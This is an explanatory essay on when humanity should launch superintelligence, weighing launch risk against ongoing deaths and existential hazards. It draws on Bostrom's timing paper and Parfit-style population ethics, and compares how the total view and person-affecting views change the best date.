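# When to build superintelligence: the interests of people alive today and of all future people

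## The question and the two viewpoints

The optimal timing of superintelligence is a problem in ethics and decision theory about when, if ever, humanity should launch an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. Launching soon carries a higher chance that the system will be catastrophically unsafe. Waiting gives researchers time to lower that chance, but about 170,000 people die each day, and some of them would have lived much longer if a safe superintelligence had arrived in time to transform medicine.

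Neither option is safe, and the best date depends on how quickly the danger of launching falls, how quickly people die in the meantime, and whose losses count. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and medicine can still choose different dates if one counts only people alive now and the other counts everyone who might ever live.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice of when to build superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics of AI development prefer. Anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is unharmed, but a patient with advanced coronary disease risks death either way. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the day, while going without it carries a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over the months. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but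 not indefinitely.

The comparison fits each individual well but humanity as a whole less well. Without some medical breakthrough, everyone now alive will die, but new people will replace them, and the species could in principle continue for a very long time without superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about timing comes from this difference.

### The basic terms

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same definition alongside a looser term, "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution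 did. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom declines to give a precise definition because he thinks his argument does not depend on one. He makes one large simplification by treating the launch as a single event on a single date. Real deployment may well be gradual, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply.

An existential risk, by the standard definition repeated in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, is a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. By this definition, a terrible war is not an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovers from it.

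Launch risk is the probability that launching superintelligence at a given time causes an existential catastrophe. In the surgical comparison, it is the chance of dying on the operating table. People often call it P(doom), but not everyone uses that term the same way. Bostrom (2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction or, more generally, the expected share of the population that dies at launch. On that measure, a launch that is certain to kill half of humanity and a launch with an even chance of killing everyone both score 50%. A person alive today faces the same odds in both cases, but the consequences for the long-term future differ because about four billion survivors of the first launch could rebuild. The measure also leaves out catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as the "false utopia" in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which looks desirable but has irreversibly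 lost things essential to human flourishing.

A yearly hazard rate is the chance that something happens within a year, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler with a one-in-ten chance of failing each winter will more likely than not have failed by the end of the seventh. Two rates of this kind matter for the launch date:

- Background mortality is the yearly chance that a living person dies if nobody launches superintelligence. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life.
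- Background existential hazard is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from any source while superintelligence is still unlaunched. An engineered pandemic could be one such source. This rate is much harder to estimate, since nobody has a record of past cases to count.

Both are examples of state risk, which builds up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable condition. Launch risk is a transition risk, which people run once, when they leave that condition. A family on the roof of a flooded house faces state risk every hour they stay and transition risk when they wade out. If the water is going down, waiting makes it safer to wade out. Whether to wait depends on how fast the water is falling and how long the roof will hold.

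Decision theorists compare such gambles by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £200 has an expected value of £2. In the debate over when to build superintelligence, the stakes are years of life or, for those who take the longer view, the whole future of civilisation.

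### Two dates, two rankings

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people. People debating when to build superintelligence mostly use the version that counts only people who exist now. On an impersonal view, the good of all possible future people counts too, including those whose existence depends on what we do. The most common impersonal view is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains.

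A simple example shows how the two viewpoints differ. Suppose that launching today carries a 5% launch risk and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, so that it falls to 1.7% after ten years. Suppose also that background mortality is 2.5%, which is Bostrom's figure, and that the background existential hazard is 0.1% a year, which is purely illustrative.

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
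|---|---|---|
| Launch risk | 5% | 1.7% |
| Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | 95% | 77% |
| Chance that humanity keeps its long future | 95% | 97% |

For people alive today, launching now is clearly better than waiting ten years. About 22% of them would die during the wait, and the fall of some three percentage points in launch risk is far too small to make up for that. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's mortality at roughly the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, an average person can expect about 1,330 more years of life if the launch happens now and about 1,080 if it happens after the wait. When any launch date is allowed, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still finds that launching as soon as possible is best for a 5% risk that falls by a tenth a year.

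Waiting ten more years is better for the long future. Background hazards during that time lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, but the safer launch raises it by more than three.

The first answer holds up fairly well if the chosen numbers change. A constant 2.5% annual death rate overstates deaths in the near term, because most people alive today are not close to the end of their lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is under 1% of the world's population. Over ten years that comes to roughly 8%, not 22%, and the 77% in the table rises to about 91%, which is still below 95%. The second answer is more sensitive because it depends on the assumed background existential hazard of 0.1% a year. If that hazard were above about a third of one per cent a year, launching now would also be better for the long future than waiting ten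 years.

The impersonal view therefore does not always favor delay. The launch risk is the same from both viewpoints. The main difference is how much is lost by waiting a year. For existing people, that loss includes every ordinary death during the year. On the impersonal view those deaths are also real losses, but they are tiny beside the value of all the lives that could follow, so what matters about waiting is the chance that the whole sequence of generations ends.

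### Why the launch date matters to people who do not exist yet

It can seem odd to ask the timing question on behalf of future people. Someone who will be born in the year 3000 is not ill now and waiting for a cure. A different launch date would also change who meets whom and who has children, so different people would probably be alive in the year 3000.

But the launch date also changes the probability that there is a long future. On an impersonal view, a future full of good lives is better than an empty one, whoever lives them, so any date that makes such a future more likely has something in its favour. Delay means that some good lives begin later or never, but Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Forethought traces how he later turned this point into maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an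 outcome without existential catastrophe.

That aim does not settle the date by itself, as Bostrom's early work shows. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he asked whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, and judged this by overall existential risk. He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. Once built, it could help remove other existential risks, and his main example was war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. Humanity may therefore avoid the nanotechnology risk if superintelligence comes first, but has to survive both risks if nanotechnology does. He concluded that the way to minimise the total risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

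The argument works if the gamble is about equally dangerous whenever humanity takes it, because waiting then adds state risk without reducing launch risk. If launch risk falls with time, the conclusion depends on how fast it falls compared with how fast state risk accumulates. The phrase "with great care" suggests some waiting, since care takes time, but the paper does not work out how much. On his homepage, Bostrom describes the paper as "cursory notes; not very in-depth".

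### Bostrom's 2026 paper and the missing impersonal analysis

The 2026 paper is much more thorough, but it covers only part of the problem, which Bostrom defines with two distinctions. One separates mundane from arcane considerations. Mundane considerations are those that most educated people today would not find outlandish once they grant that the technology is possible, such as death rates, medical progress, and the chance that an AI system goes wrong. The rest are arcane, and Bostrom's examples include aliens, the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, bargains between superintelligences, the moral status of digital minds, and the ethics of infinite worlds. He thinks these matter, but that introducing them at the start would obscure simpler points. They could also make the calculations unworkable, because if they are included, a person's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite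 with or without superintelligence.

The other distinction is between the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives. According to Bostrom, the risk of individual death stands out from the person-affecting perspective, while existential risk becomes a central concern from the impersonal one. Combining the two distinctions gives four possible inquiries, and the 2026 paper carries out the mundane person-affecting one.

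Bostrom originally planned to include an analysis from the impersonal viewpoint, with the aim of minimising existential risk. In a note at the top of the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer, and that this future work "might never get done". He also warns that working out which date is best all things considered would require other important factors that the paper does not cover.

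Judging by his public lists, Bostrom seems not to have published the impersonal analysis. A copy of his homepage that the website Longterm Wiki held in April 2026 had the 2026 timing paper at the top of its recent additions, with no sequel. In August 2026 the selected papers on his homepage included his two impersonal papers from 2003, but no impersonal companion to the 2026 paper. He also says there that many of his papers trace out what follows from one particular set of assumptions, and that readers who see only some of them often mistake his overall views. The 2026 paper is therefore best read as an answer to what would be good for people alive today, not as his verdict on when to launch.

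Most earlier work on the trade-off took the impersonal viewpoint, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. Bostrom lists several examples in a footnote. The closest to the timing question is a 2021 model by Binder, which compares the state risk of waiting with the transition risk of launching. Others come from economics. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period in which it can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In 2024, Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Together, these works provide most of the material for the companion paper that Bostrom planned.

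Working out a launch date starts with deciding whose interests count. The next step is to estimate how much is lost in a year of delay and how much launch risk that year removes, and to calculate the best date on each view from those estimates. The person-affecting answer then has to be tested against less simplified assumptions about people's lives, and the impersonal answer against doubts about whether minimising existential risk is the right goal. The last step is to combine the two views and ask what use the result is when nobody controls the date.

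## Choosing whose interests count

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is larger. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

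Suppose that eight billion people each have 40 years left to live. The 99% war takes about 317 billion years of life from them, and killing the remaining 80 million people takes another 3 billion. For someone who counts only those losses, going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction.

If later generations count too, and the survivors' descendants would rebuild to eight billion and stay at that number for a billion years, then killing the last 1% removes eight billion billion years of life. Even if the 99% war left the world almost empty for ten thousand years before the population recovered, it would remove at most 80 trillion years of life, a hundred thousand times less.

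Choosing a launch date raises the same question of how much worse it is for everyone to die at once than for many people to die one by one while humanity carries on.

Parfit noticed that two different groups share his ranking. Classical utilitarians care about the total sum of happiness, nearly all of which lies in the future. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. So a person can reject the total view and still think extinction would be by far the worst outcome.

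### The total view

Because the total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, it can favour a larger population with worse lives over a smaller one with better lives. On this view, a world of twenty billion people is better than a world of ten billion if each life in the larger world is a little more than half as good as each life in the smaller one. Parfit compares this to two bottles that are each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle.

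Much of the view's appeal is that people's interests count equally whenever they live. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger, the distance is no excuse, and Parfit thought the same of distance in time. He therefore objected to economists' habit of discounting future harms by a fixed percentage a year. At a rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

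The best-known objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total wellbeing matters, then ten billion people with excellent lives would be a worse outcome than some much larger population whose members all have lives barely worth living. Parfit compared this to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each. He found the conclusion very hard to accept, and he didn't think defenders of the total view could dismiss it by saying that nobody will ever face such a choice.

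The Repugnant Conclusion is only a limited objection to using the total view to choose a launch date, because the choice isn't between a small population with excellent lives and a vast one with lives barely worth living. The total view matters here because of the weight it gives to extinction, and Parfit's second group reaches the same ranking without adding up tiny amounts of welfare across many people.

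A more pressing objection is that the living count for almost nothing. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ biological humans, assuming ten billion people around each star. The eight billion people alive today are less than one ten-trillionth of that. He calculated that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same ratio, if the wait itself added no hazards, lowering the risk by one in ten million would be worth a delay of a hundred years, during which almost everyone now alive would die.

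Defenders of the total view can reply that it gives each living person the same weight as anyone else, and that the living lose out only because there could be so many other people. This shows that the view is unbiased, but it doesn't address the worry about how much anyone may demand of people alive today. Parfit allowed that we may have no duty to benefit others when the sacrifice would be too great. Someone could therefore accept the total view about which outcome is best and still deny that people alive today must give up their chance of rescue to bring it about.

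### Counting only particular people

The main alternative began as a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had complained that utilitarians must want people to have as many happy children as possible. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answered that this misreads the theory. When utilitarians say that everyone should be as happy as possible, he argued, they mean that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be.

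Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of Fervians is about to rise sharply. The reason is that a city of very happy Martians will soon become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier, and the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. Narveson thought that having a happy child in order to increase the general happiness involves the same trick, because the child did not exist before and so has not become happier.

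He also compared creating people to making promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as we can just to keep them. In the same way, he argued, we have duties to the people who exist, but no duty to create more people. He therefore denied that a universe with people in it is morally better, as such, than one without. Narveson later summed up his position by writing that utilitarians are committed to making people happy but not to making happy people, a phrase philosophers still use.

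Bostrom's 2026 paper uses the version of this idea that counts only people who exist now. This version is attractive in the timing debate because a woman who dies of cancer a year before a superintelligence cures it has lost something enormous, and we can say who lost it. By contrast, if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 lose nothing, because they never exist.

It seems arbitrary to count only the interests of people who exist now. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The child does not exist when the glass is dropped, but the injury is as real as any other, and burying the glass would have prevented it. It is natural, then, to count everyone who will exist whatever we choose. Philosophers sometimes call this view necessitarianism, because these people's existence is necessary as far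 as our choice goes. The child will be born and walk in the wood whether or not anyone buries the glass, so necessitarianism counts the child's interests.

When choosing a launch date, the wider view adds almost nobody in practice, because of how people come to exist. It looks like a sensible compromise because it seems to include our grandchildren and their grandchildren.

### The non-identity problem

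Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been someone else. Parfit argued that this is true on every plausible theory of what makes a person who they are.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, illustrates what he called the non-identity problem with two women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die at forty instead of eighty. Refusing it would clearly wrong her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different, healthy child who lives to eighty.

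Most people think that Clare ought to wait before having a child. But if she does not wait, it is hard to say whom she has harmed. Her child has a life well worth living, and waiting would not have given that child a longer one, because a different child would have existed instead.

The same thing happens with large policies. A policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these changes affect more people over time. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. He supposed that about three centuries after an ordinary economic policy was adopted, everyone alive would owe their existence to it.

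The launch of a superintelligence would probably change who is born much faster. It would be in the news everywhere on the same day, and it could soon change most people's work, health and plans. If the launch comes in 2030 on one path and 2040 on another, almost every child conceived after 2030 will be a different child on the two paths. A delay of a few years therefore makes almost no future person better or worse off. Someone born in 2060 after the late launch cannot complain that an earlier one would have spared her a childhood illness, because she would not have existed if the launch had come earlier.

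This means that neither hurrying nor waiting would be better for particular future people. People often argue that we should hurry so that future generations don't miss out on better medicine, or wait so that they inherit a safer world. Both may still be good reasons if they are about how well life will go for whoever is alive then, but such reasons are impersonal, so someone who counts only particular people cannot use them.

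A view that counts only people who will exist whatever we do therefore counts hardly more people than those already alive. In 2003 Bostrom described a person-affecting view on which we have obligations both to existing people and to those who will come to exist, but he noted in a footnote that any action with a significant effect on the future will very probably change who those later people are. He made an exception for children already on the way. About 130 million children are born each year, so perhaps 100 million are in the womb at any moment. Including them raises the number of people who count by little more than 1%.

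The interests of a few people not yet conceived also count if the launch is some years away. Suppose the choice is between launching in five years and launching in fifteen, and people live much the same lives on both paths until the fifth year. The same children would be conceived before then on either path, so their interests count too. In practice, a decision to delay would probably change people's lives, and therefore which children they conceive, as soon as governments announced it.

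### People born during the delay

About 1.3 billion people will be born during a ten-year wait, roughly one in seven of those alive at the end of it. Are they a reason to wait, a reason not to, or neither?

The decision to wait is separate from the later decision to launch. If a girl is born because of the delay and dies at nine when the launch goes wrong, the decision to wait was not worse for her, since without it she would never have lived. Parfit's Risky Policy example has the same structure. In it, a community buries nuclear waste carelessly, and centuries later the radiation kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. All of them owe their existence to the policy, so it was not worse for any of them.

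The decision to launch is different because the girl exists by then. Launching could kill her, while waiting another year might not. Anyone who counts the interests of people who exist at that point has to count hers.

A person who applies the existing-people view afresh each year is considering a different population each time. In Bostrom's simplest model this doesn't change the date, because everyone has the same chance of dying each year and so the same reason to hurry. But real people age. In ten years, the survivors of today's population will be older and have more reason to hurry, while the 1.3 billion children born in the meantime will have little risk of dying during a longer wait. A plan made today only for people now alive would therefore tend to set an earlier date than the people alive in ten years would choose.

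Counting everyone alive at the time of the decision seems better than counting only those alive when planning began. It would be hard to tell a nine-year-old that her life does not matter because she was born after the planning started. But on this person-affecting view, a delay is not better because it leads to her birth. On the total view, her life does count in favour of the delay, but the lives of the different children who would have been born after an early launch count in favour of launching early. The two groups roughly cancel out unless one is larger or has better lives.

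### Does it matter that nobody is worse off?

Parfit tested the importance of non-identity with a choice between two medical programmes, when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a treatable condition and cure it, so that 1,000 children a year are born healthy instead of with a handicap. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap.

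Cancelling the pregnancy programme is worse for particular children, who would otherwise have been cured, while cancelling the other programme is worse for nobody. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and most of the people he knew of agreed. He called this the No-Difference View. If this view is right, what matters is how well people's lives go, regardless of whether the same people would have existed anyway.

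By 2017, Parfit accepted that many philosophers did not share this view. Some hold a Two-Tier View, on which we have reasons to avoid bad effects on future people even when those effects are worse for nobody, but weaker reasons than if someone were worse off. This is an attractive middle position for ordinary policies, but when applied to extinction it may favor future people almost entirely. If the weaker reasons extend to happy lives that never begin, and each such life gets a hundredth of the weight of an existing one, then Bostrom's 10²³ people still count as much as 10²¹ existing people. Giving the interests of the living significant weight would require a much steeper discount, or a limit on how much the unborn can count in total.

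Parfit had also changed his own solution, and no longer wanted a purely impersonal principle. He proposed instead that causing a person to exist can be good for that person, even though never existing would not have been bad for them. On such a "wide" person-affecting principle, Clare should wait because she would benefit the later child more than the earlier one. The principle still requires value to be value for someone, but it can count benefits to anyone who might ever live. In *Reasons and Persons* he had shown that a version which adds up all these benefits ranks populations much as the total view does, and also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. He came to think that one of the wide principles could avoid that conclusion, but he died in January 2017 with the paper unfinished.

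Person-affecting views can therefore support different launch dates, depending on whether they accept that a person can benefit by coming into existence. A view that accepts this is close to the total view, because it implies that extinction would prevent an immense number of benefits.

### The asymmetry

Many people's beliefs about having children don't fully fit either side. Parfit described two possible children. The Wretched Child would live for only a few years, in pain that nobody could fully relieve. The Happy Child would have a good life, without making anyone else worse off. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive the Wretched Child, but many also think there is no moral reason to conceive the Happy Child, a pair of beliefs known as the asymmetry.

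Narveson's explanation was that a person can fail in the duty to relieve suffering only if somebody suffers. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child cause such suffering, but parents who decide against having a happy child fail nobody, because no child is less happy than he might have been. Bennett (1978) similarly argued in *On maximizing happiness* that creating a miserable life is wrong because of the misery of an actual person, not because of a threat to a merely possible one.

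Someone who accepts the asymmetry counts the people alive today and any future people whose lives would be miserable. Children born during a delay into lives of unrelieved suffering then count against waiting. But on this view, a launch that leaves humanity alive under some permanent cruelty would also be far worse than one that kills everyone.

The explanation contradicts itself when the options would make different people miserable. Parfit compared a world in which Jack has a terrible life and Jill never exists with one in which Jill has the terrible life and Jack never exists. Jack's world is bad for Jack and does Jill no good, so it is the worse of the two. But by the same reasoning, Jill's world is also the worse of the two. Two launch dates that led to equal misery for different people would produce the same contradiction. The obvious fix is to compare amounts of misery regardless of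 who suffers it, but that adds an impersonal element to the view.

A harder problem comes from the size of the future. Suppose one life in a thousand is not worth living. At the present birth rate, a billion more years of humanity would include over a hundred trillion such lives. If these lives count against the future and happy lives count for nothing, extinction is better than survival, and the last step in Parfit's comparison makes the outcome better. Very few people who find the asymmetry natural want to accept that conclusion.

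In his June 2024 Parfit Memorial Lecture, *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer tries to keep the asymmetry without this result. He distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit us to. On his view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it. The happiness in that life never requires us to create it, but it can make creating it permissible. People may therefore have children who will suffer somewhat, as all children do, without being obliged to have any.

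Pummer applies the same idea to the non-identity problem. We can be required to choose the future in which people's lives go better, if they go better because they contain less suffering. This requirement applies to a polluting policy that leaves later generations ill. It is less clear whether it applies to Clare, whose child would carry a disease but feel no ill effects before dying at forty, and would mainly miss out on forty more good years. On this view, humanity may choose a launch date to secure a long and happy future, but has no duty to do so for the sake of the people who would live in it.

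### Extinction that harms nobody

On every view so far, a launch that kills eight billion people is a catastrophe. The views differ most over an extinction that nobody minds. Parfit opened his last paper with a case that could almost have been written about superintelligence. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and once they have all died, nobody is left. Has anything gone wrong?

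If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, the answer is no. Parfit thought this view deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. He admitted that it was not obviously mistaken, because people naturally doubt that something can be bad when it is bad for no one.

The case matters for timing because an early launch might have this result. For example, launching now might give everyone alive a thousand good years but leave humanity without descendants, while launching in twenty years would give the survivors the same thousand years and also secure humanity's long-term future. Someone who counts only existing people would have to prefer the early launch, because many of them would die during those twenty years.

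One reply is that existing people care about more than their own survival. They want their children to flourish, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom accepts this, and notes that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. Counting these wishes gives the future some weight, but only as far as living people care about it. In Parfit's case everybody chose the thousand years, so their wishes give no reason to object.

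The philosopher David Boonin defended a different view in a 2014 book on the non-identity problem. As Parfit describes it, Boonin agrees that an outcome can be much worse without being worse for anyone, but denies that it is wrong to bring such an outcome about. Boonin compares this to keeping money that we could give to an aid agency. It would be better if we gave enough to save a distant child, but most people do not think it wrong to keep the money. He concedes that his view is hard to accept when a policy will kill tens of thousands of people centuries from now so that we can live slightly better, but he thinks every other solution is worse.

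In reply, Parfit proposed that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we had an alternative that would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. This is convincing in Clare's case, since she can simply wait two months, but it helps much less with superintelligence. Waiting a year to launch is worse for the people who die during that year but whom a successful launch would have saved. Parfit's principle therefore does not imply that an early launch is wrong, and Boonin's comparison with aid is more apt here, because avoiding the worse outcome requires a large sacrifice.

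The objection from painless extinction is still strong. Most people believe it matters at least somewhat whether anyone comes after us, and the existing-people view leaves this out. But that view rightly counts the harm a delay would do to people alive today, which the total view gives almost no weight. Neither view seems adequate alone, so some philosophers prefer to give weight to several views at once.

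The table sets out what each view counts when someone compares launching now with waiting another year.

| View | Whose interests count | Cost of waiting a year | Cost of launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Everyone who might ever live, equally | Mainly the chance that some other disaster ends the long future; the year's deaths add very little | The chance of losing the long future |
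| Existing people only | Everyone alive when the decision is made | The year's deaths, including any from a disaster | The chance that the launch kills them |
| People who will exist whatever we do | Everyone alive, plus children already on the way and a few conceived before the paths diverge | Almost the same as for existing people only | Almost the same as for existing people only |
| Existing people plus the asymmetry | Everyone alive, plus future people whose lives would be miserable | The year's deaths, plus miserable lives that begin because of the wait | Deaths at launch, plus any miserable lives that follow it |
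| Wide person-affecting view, adding up all benefits | Everyone who might ever live, because existing can benefit a person | Much the same as on the total view | Much the same as on the total view |

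## Estimating what a delay costs

Waiting a year loses something on both views, and the simplest way to compare the losses is to measure each as a share of what is at stake. For existing people, that is the long life each might have after a successful launch, while on the impersonal view it is the whole future of humanity.

### The price for people alive today

Every day, 170,000 people die. How much each of them loses depends on how long they would otherwise have lived, so Bostrom estimates how many more years people alive today would live on average, with and without superintelligence.

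He estimates that without superintelligence, a person of median age has about 40 years left to live. This is global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73 years) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded down. The estimate is probably slightly low, because of the rounding and because a thirty-year-old has already survived childhood and can expect to live past 73.

Bostrom's estimate that people would live 1,400 years on average after a successful launch assumes that rejuvenation medicine works. It is based on death rates in rich countries, where between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Someone who faces the same chance of death every year can expect to live for one divided by that chance, just as it takes six rolls of a die, on average, to get a six. Bostrom uses 0.07%, and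 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400 years. Rates of 0.05% and 0.08% would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Half of all people would die within about 990 years, but a few very long lives raise the average.

Bostrom calls this figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, but it is conservative only if rejuvenation works. He also considers a more modest case, in which ageing remains untreated and a successful launch raises average remaining life from 40 years to 60.

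Suppose the launch is certain to succeed but happens a year later. At Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year, the average person loses about 34 years of expected life. One person in forty dies during the wait and loses about 1,400 years, while the survivors gain an extra year of ordinary life before the launch. At the actual death rate of about 0.75%, the average loss is a little under ten years. An 85-year-old who dies during the wait loses as much as a child who does, because rejuvenation would have given them the same prospects. In the modest case, the average person loses only about six months from a year's delay at the 2.5% rate.

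A loss of 34 years out of 1,400 is 2.4%, almost exactly the share of people who die during the wait. Making life after the launch even longer barely changes this percentage. If people could live for a million years, they would lose far more by dying before the launch, but also far more in a failed launch. So if a successful launch greatly extends life, the share of future life that existing people lose to a year's delay is roughly the share of them who die that year.

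Delaying the launch of a superintelligence would lose nearly as many lives even if it needed time to develop treatments and get them to everyone. Some of the people who die during the wait would have died even after an earlier launch, but the delay also postpones the treatments. If treatments arrive three years after the launch, launching a year later means they arrive a year later, and another year's worth of people miss them.

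Better medicine in the meantime would lower the risk of dying during the wait. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

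### Astronomical Waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many potential future people would never live if our descendants took longer to settle other star systems. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so each year of delay wastes energy that could have supported people.

His more cautious estimate assumes that our supercluster could support 10²³ biological people at one time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay prevents 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

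The other count assumes that computers can run human minds. Bostrom cites estimates that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster's 10¹³ stars could run 10³⁸. On this count, each second of delay prevents about 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom thought it mattered only that the numbers were huge.

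This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Bringing space settlement forward by a single second would add at least ten trillion lives, and hardly any charity could do as much good. Bostrom pointed out that the argument works for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live and however many other people there are.

Bostrom then argued that the priority should be to make technological development safer. If the stars remain usable for a billion years and each year is equally valuable, starting a year late loses one billionth of the total value. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total in expectation, which is equivalent to ten million years. Bostrom's figure is more than ten million years because galaxies last for billions of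 years.

If we count only biological lives, a year's delay prevents 10²¹ of the 10³⁰ lives that a billion years could hold, or one in a billion. Counting digital minds multiplies both numbers by 10¹⁵, so the fraction stays the same. The fraction depends on how long the resources last, and hardly at all on how many people they can support.

It also depends on valuing distant years nearly as much as early ones. Bostrom thought the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but the discount rate would have to be tiny. If the value of future lives shrinks by 1% a year, starting everything a year late loses about 1% of the total, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about a year's delay.

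Later estimates put the loss from delay alone even lower. In a 2013 blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, Paul Christiano argued that because the universe is more than ten billion years old, it would be surprising if some natural process were destroying much more than one part in ten billion of its usable resources each year. At a much faster rate, little would be left by now.

The expansion of space carries galaxies permanently beyond our reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the loss at about one part in five billion a year, and argued that this relative loss is the one that matters. The region we could ever reach is a sphere with a radius of about 16.7 billion light years, and the radius shrinks by about one light year each year. In proportion, a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so we lose about three parts in 16.7 billion a year, which is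 roughly Ord's figure.

On these estimates, a ten-year delay loses at most about one hundred-millionth of the future. If nothing else could go wrong in the meantime, lowering launch risk by one in a million would be worth a hundred times that loss.

### The background existential hazard

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste estimates that leaving the universe's resources unused for a decade loses about a billionth of their attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period loses a thousandth in expectation, or a million times as much. On the impersonal view, then, almost all the expected loss from waiting comes from the chance of a disaster during the wait.

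Only the hazards that a successful launch would remove count towards the harm from a delay. If asteroids would be just as dangerous after the launch as before it, waiting adds no asteroid risk. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, so much of the hazard probably counts.

Natural hazards are the easiest to estimate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. The estimate uses our long survival as evidence. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and at a hazard of one in 870,000 a year it would have had only about a one in ten chance of lasting that long, so a much higher rate is unlikely.

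We cannot learn much from this method about nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or engineered pandemics, which have not yet happened, so researchers rely on judgement. In his 2007 review of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a hazard of 0.1% a year to help decide how much to discount the future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) collects three higher estimates, from Ord, the astronomer Martin Rees, and a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The table converts all of these into yearly rates, assuming the hazard stays constant over the period.

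| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: less than 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction from natural causes | Below about 0.0001% |
| Stern: 0.1% a year | The end of humanity | 0.1% |
| Ord: one in six over about a century | Existential catastrophe, including from AI | 0.18% |
| Oxford survey: median of 19% by 2100 | Human extinction, including from AI | 0.23% |
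| Rees: 50% by 2100 | Collapse of civilisation | 0.7% |

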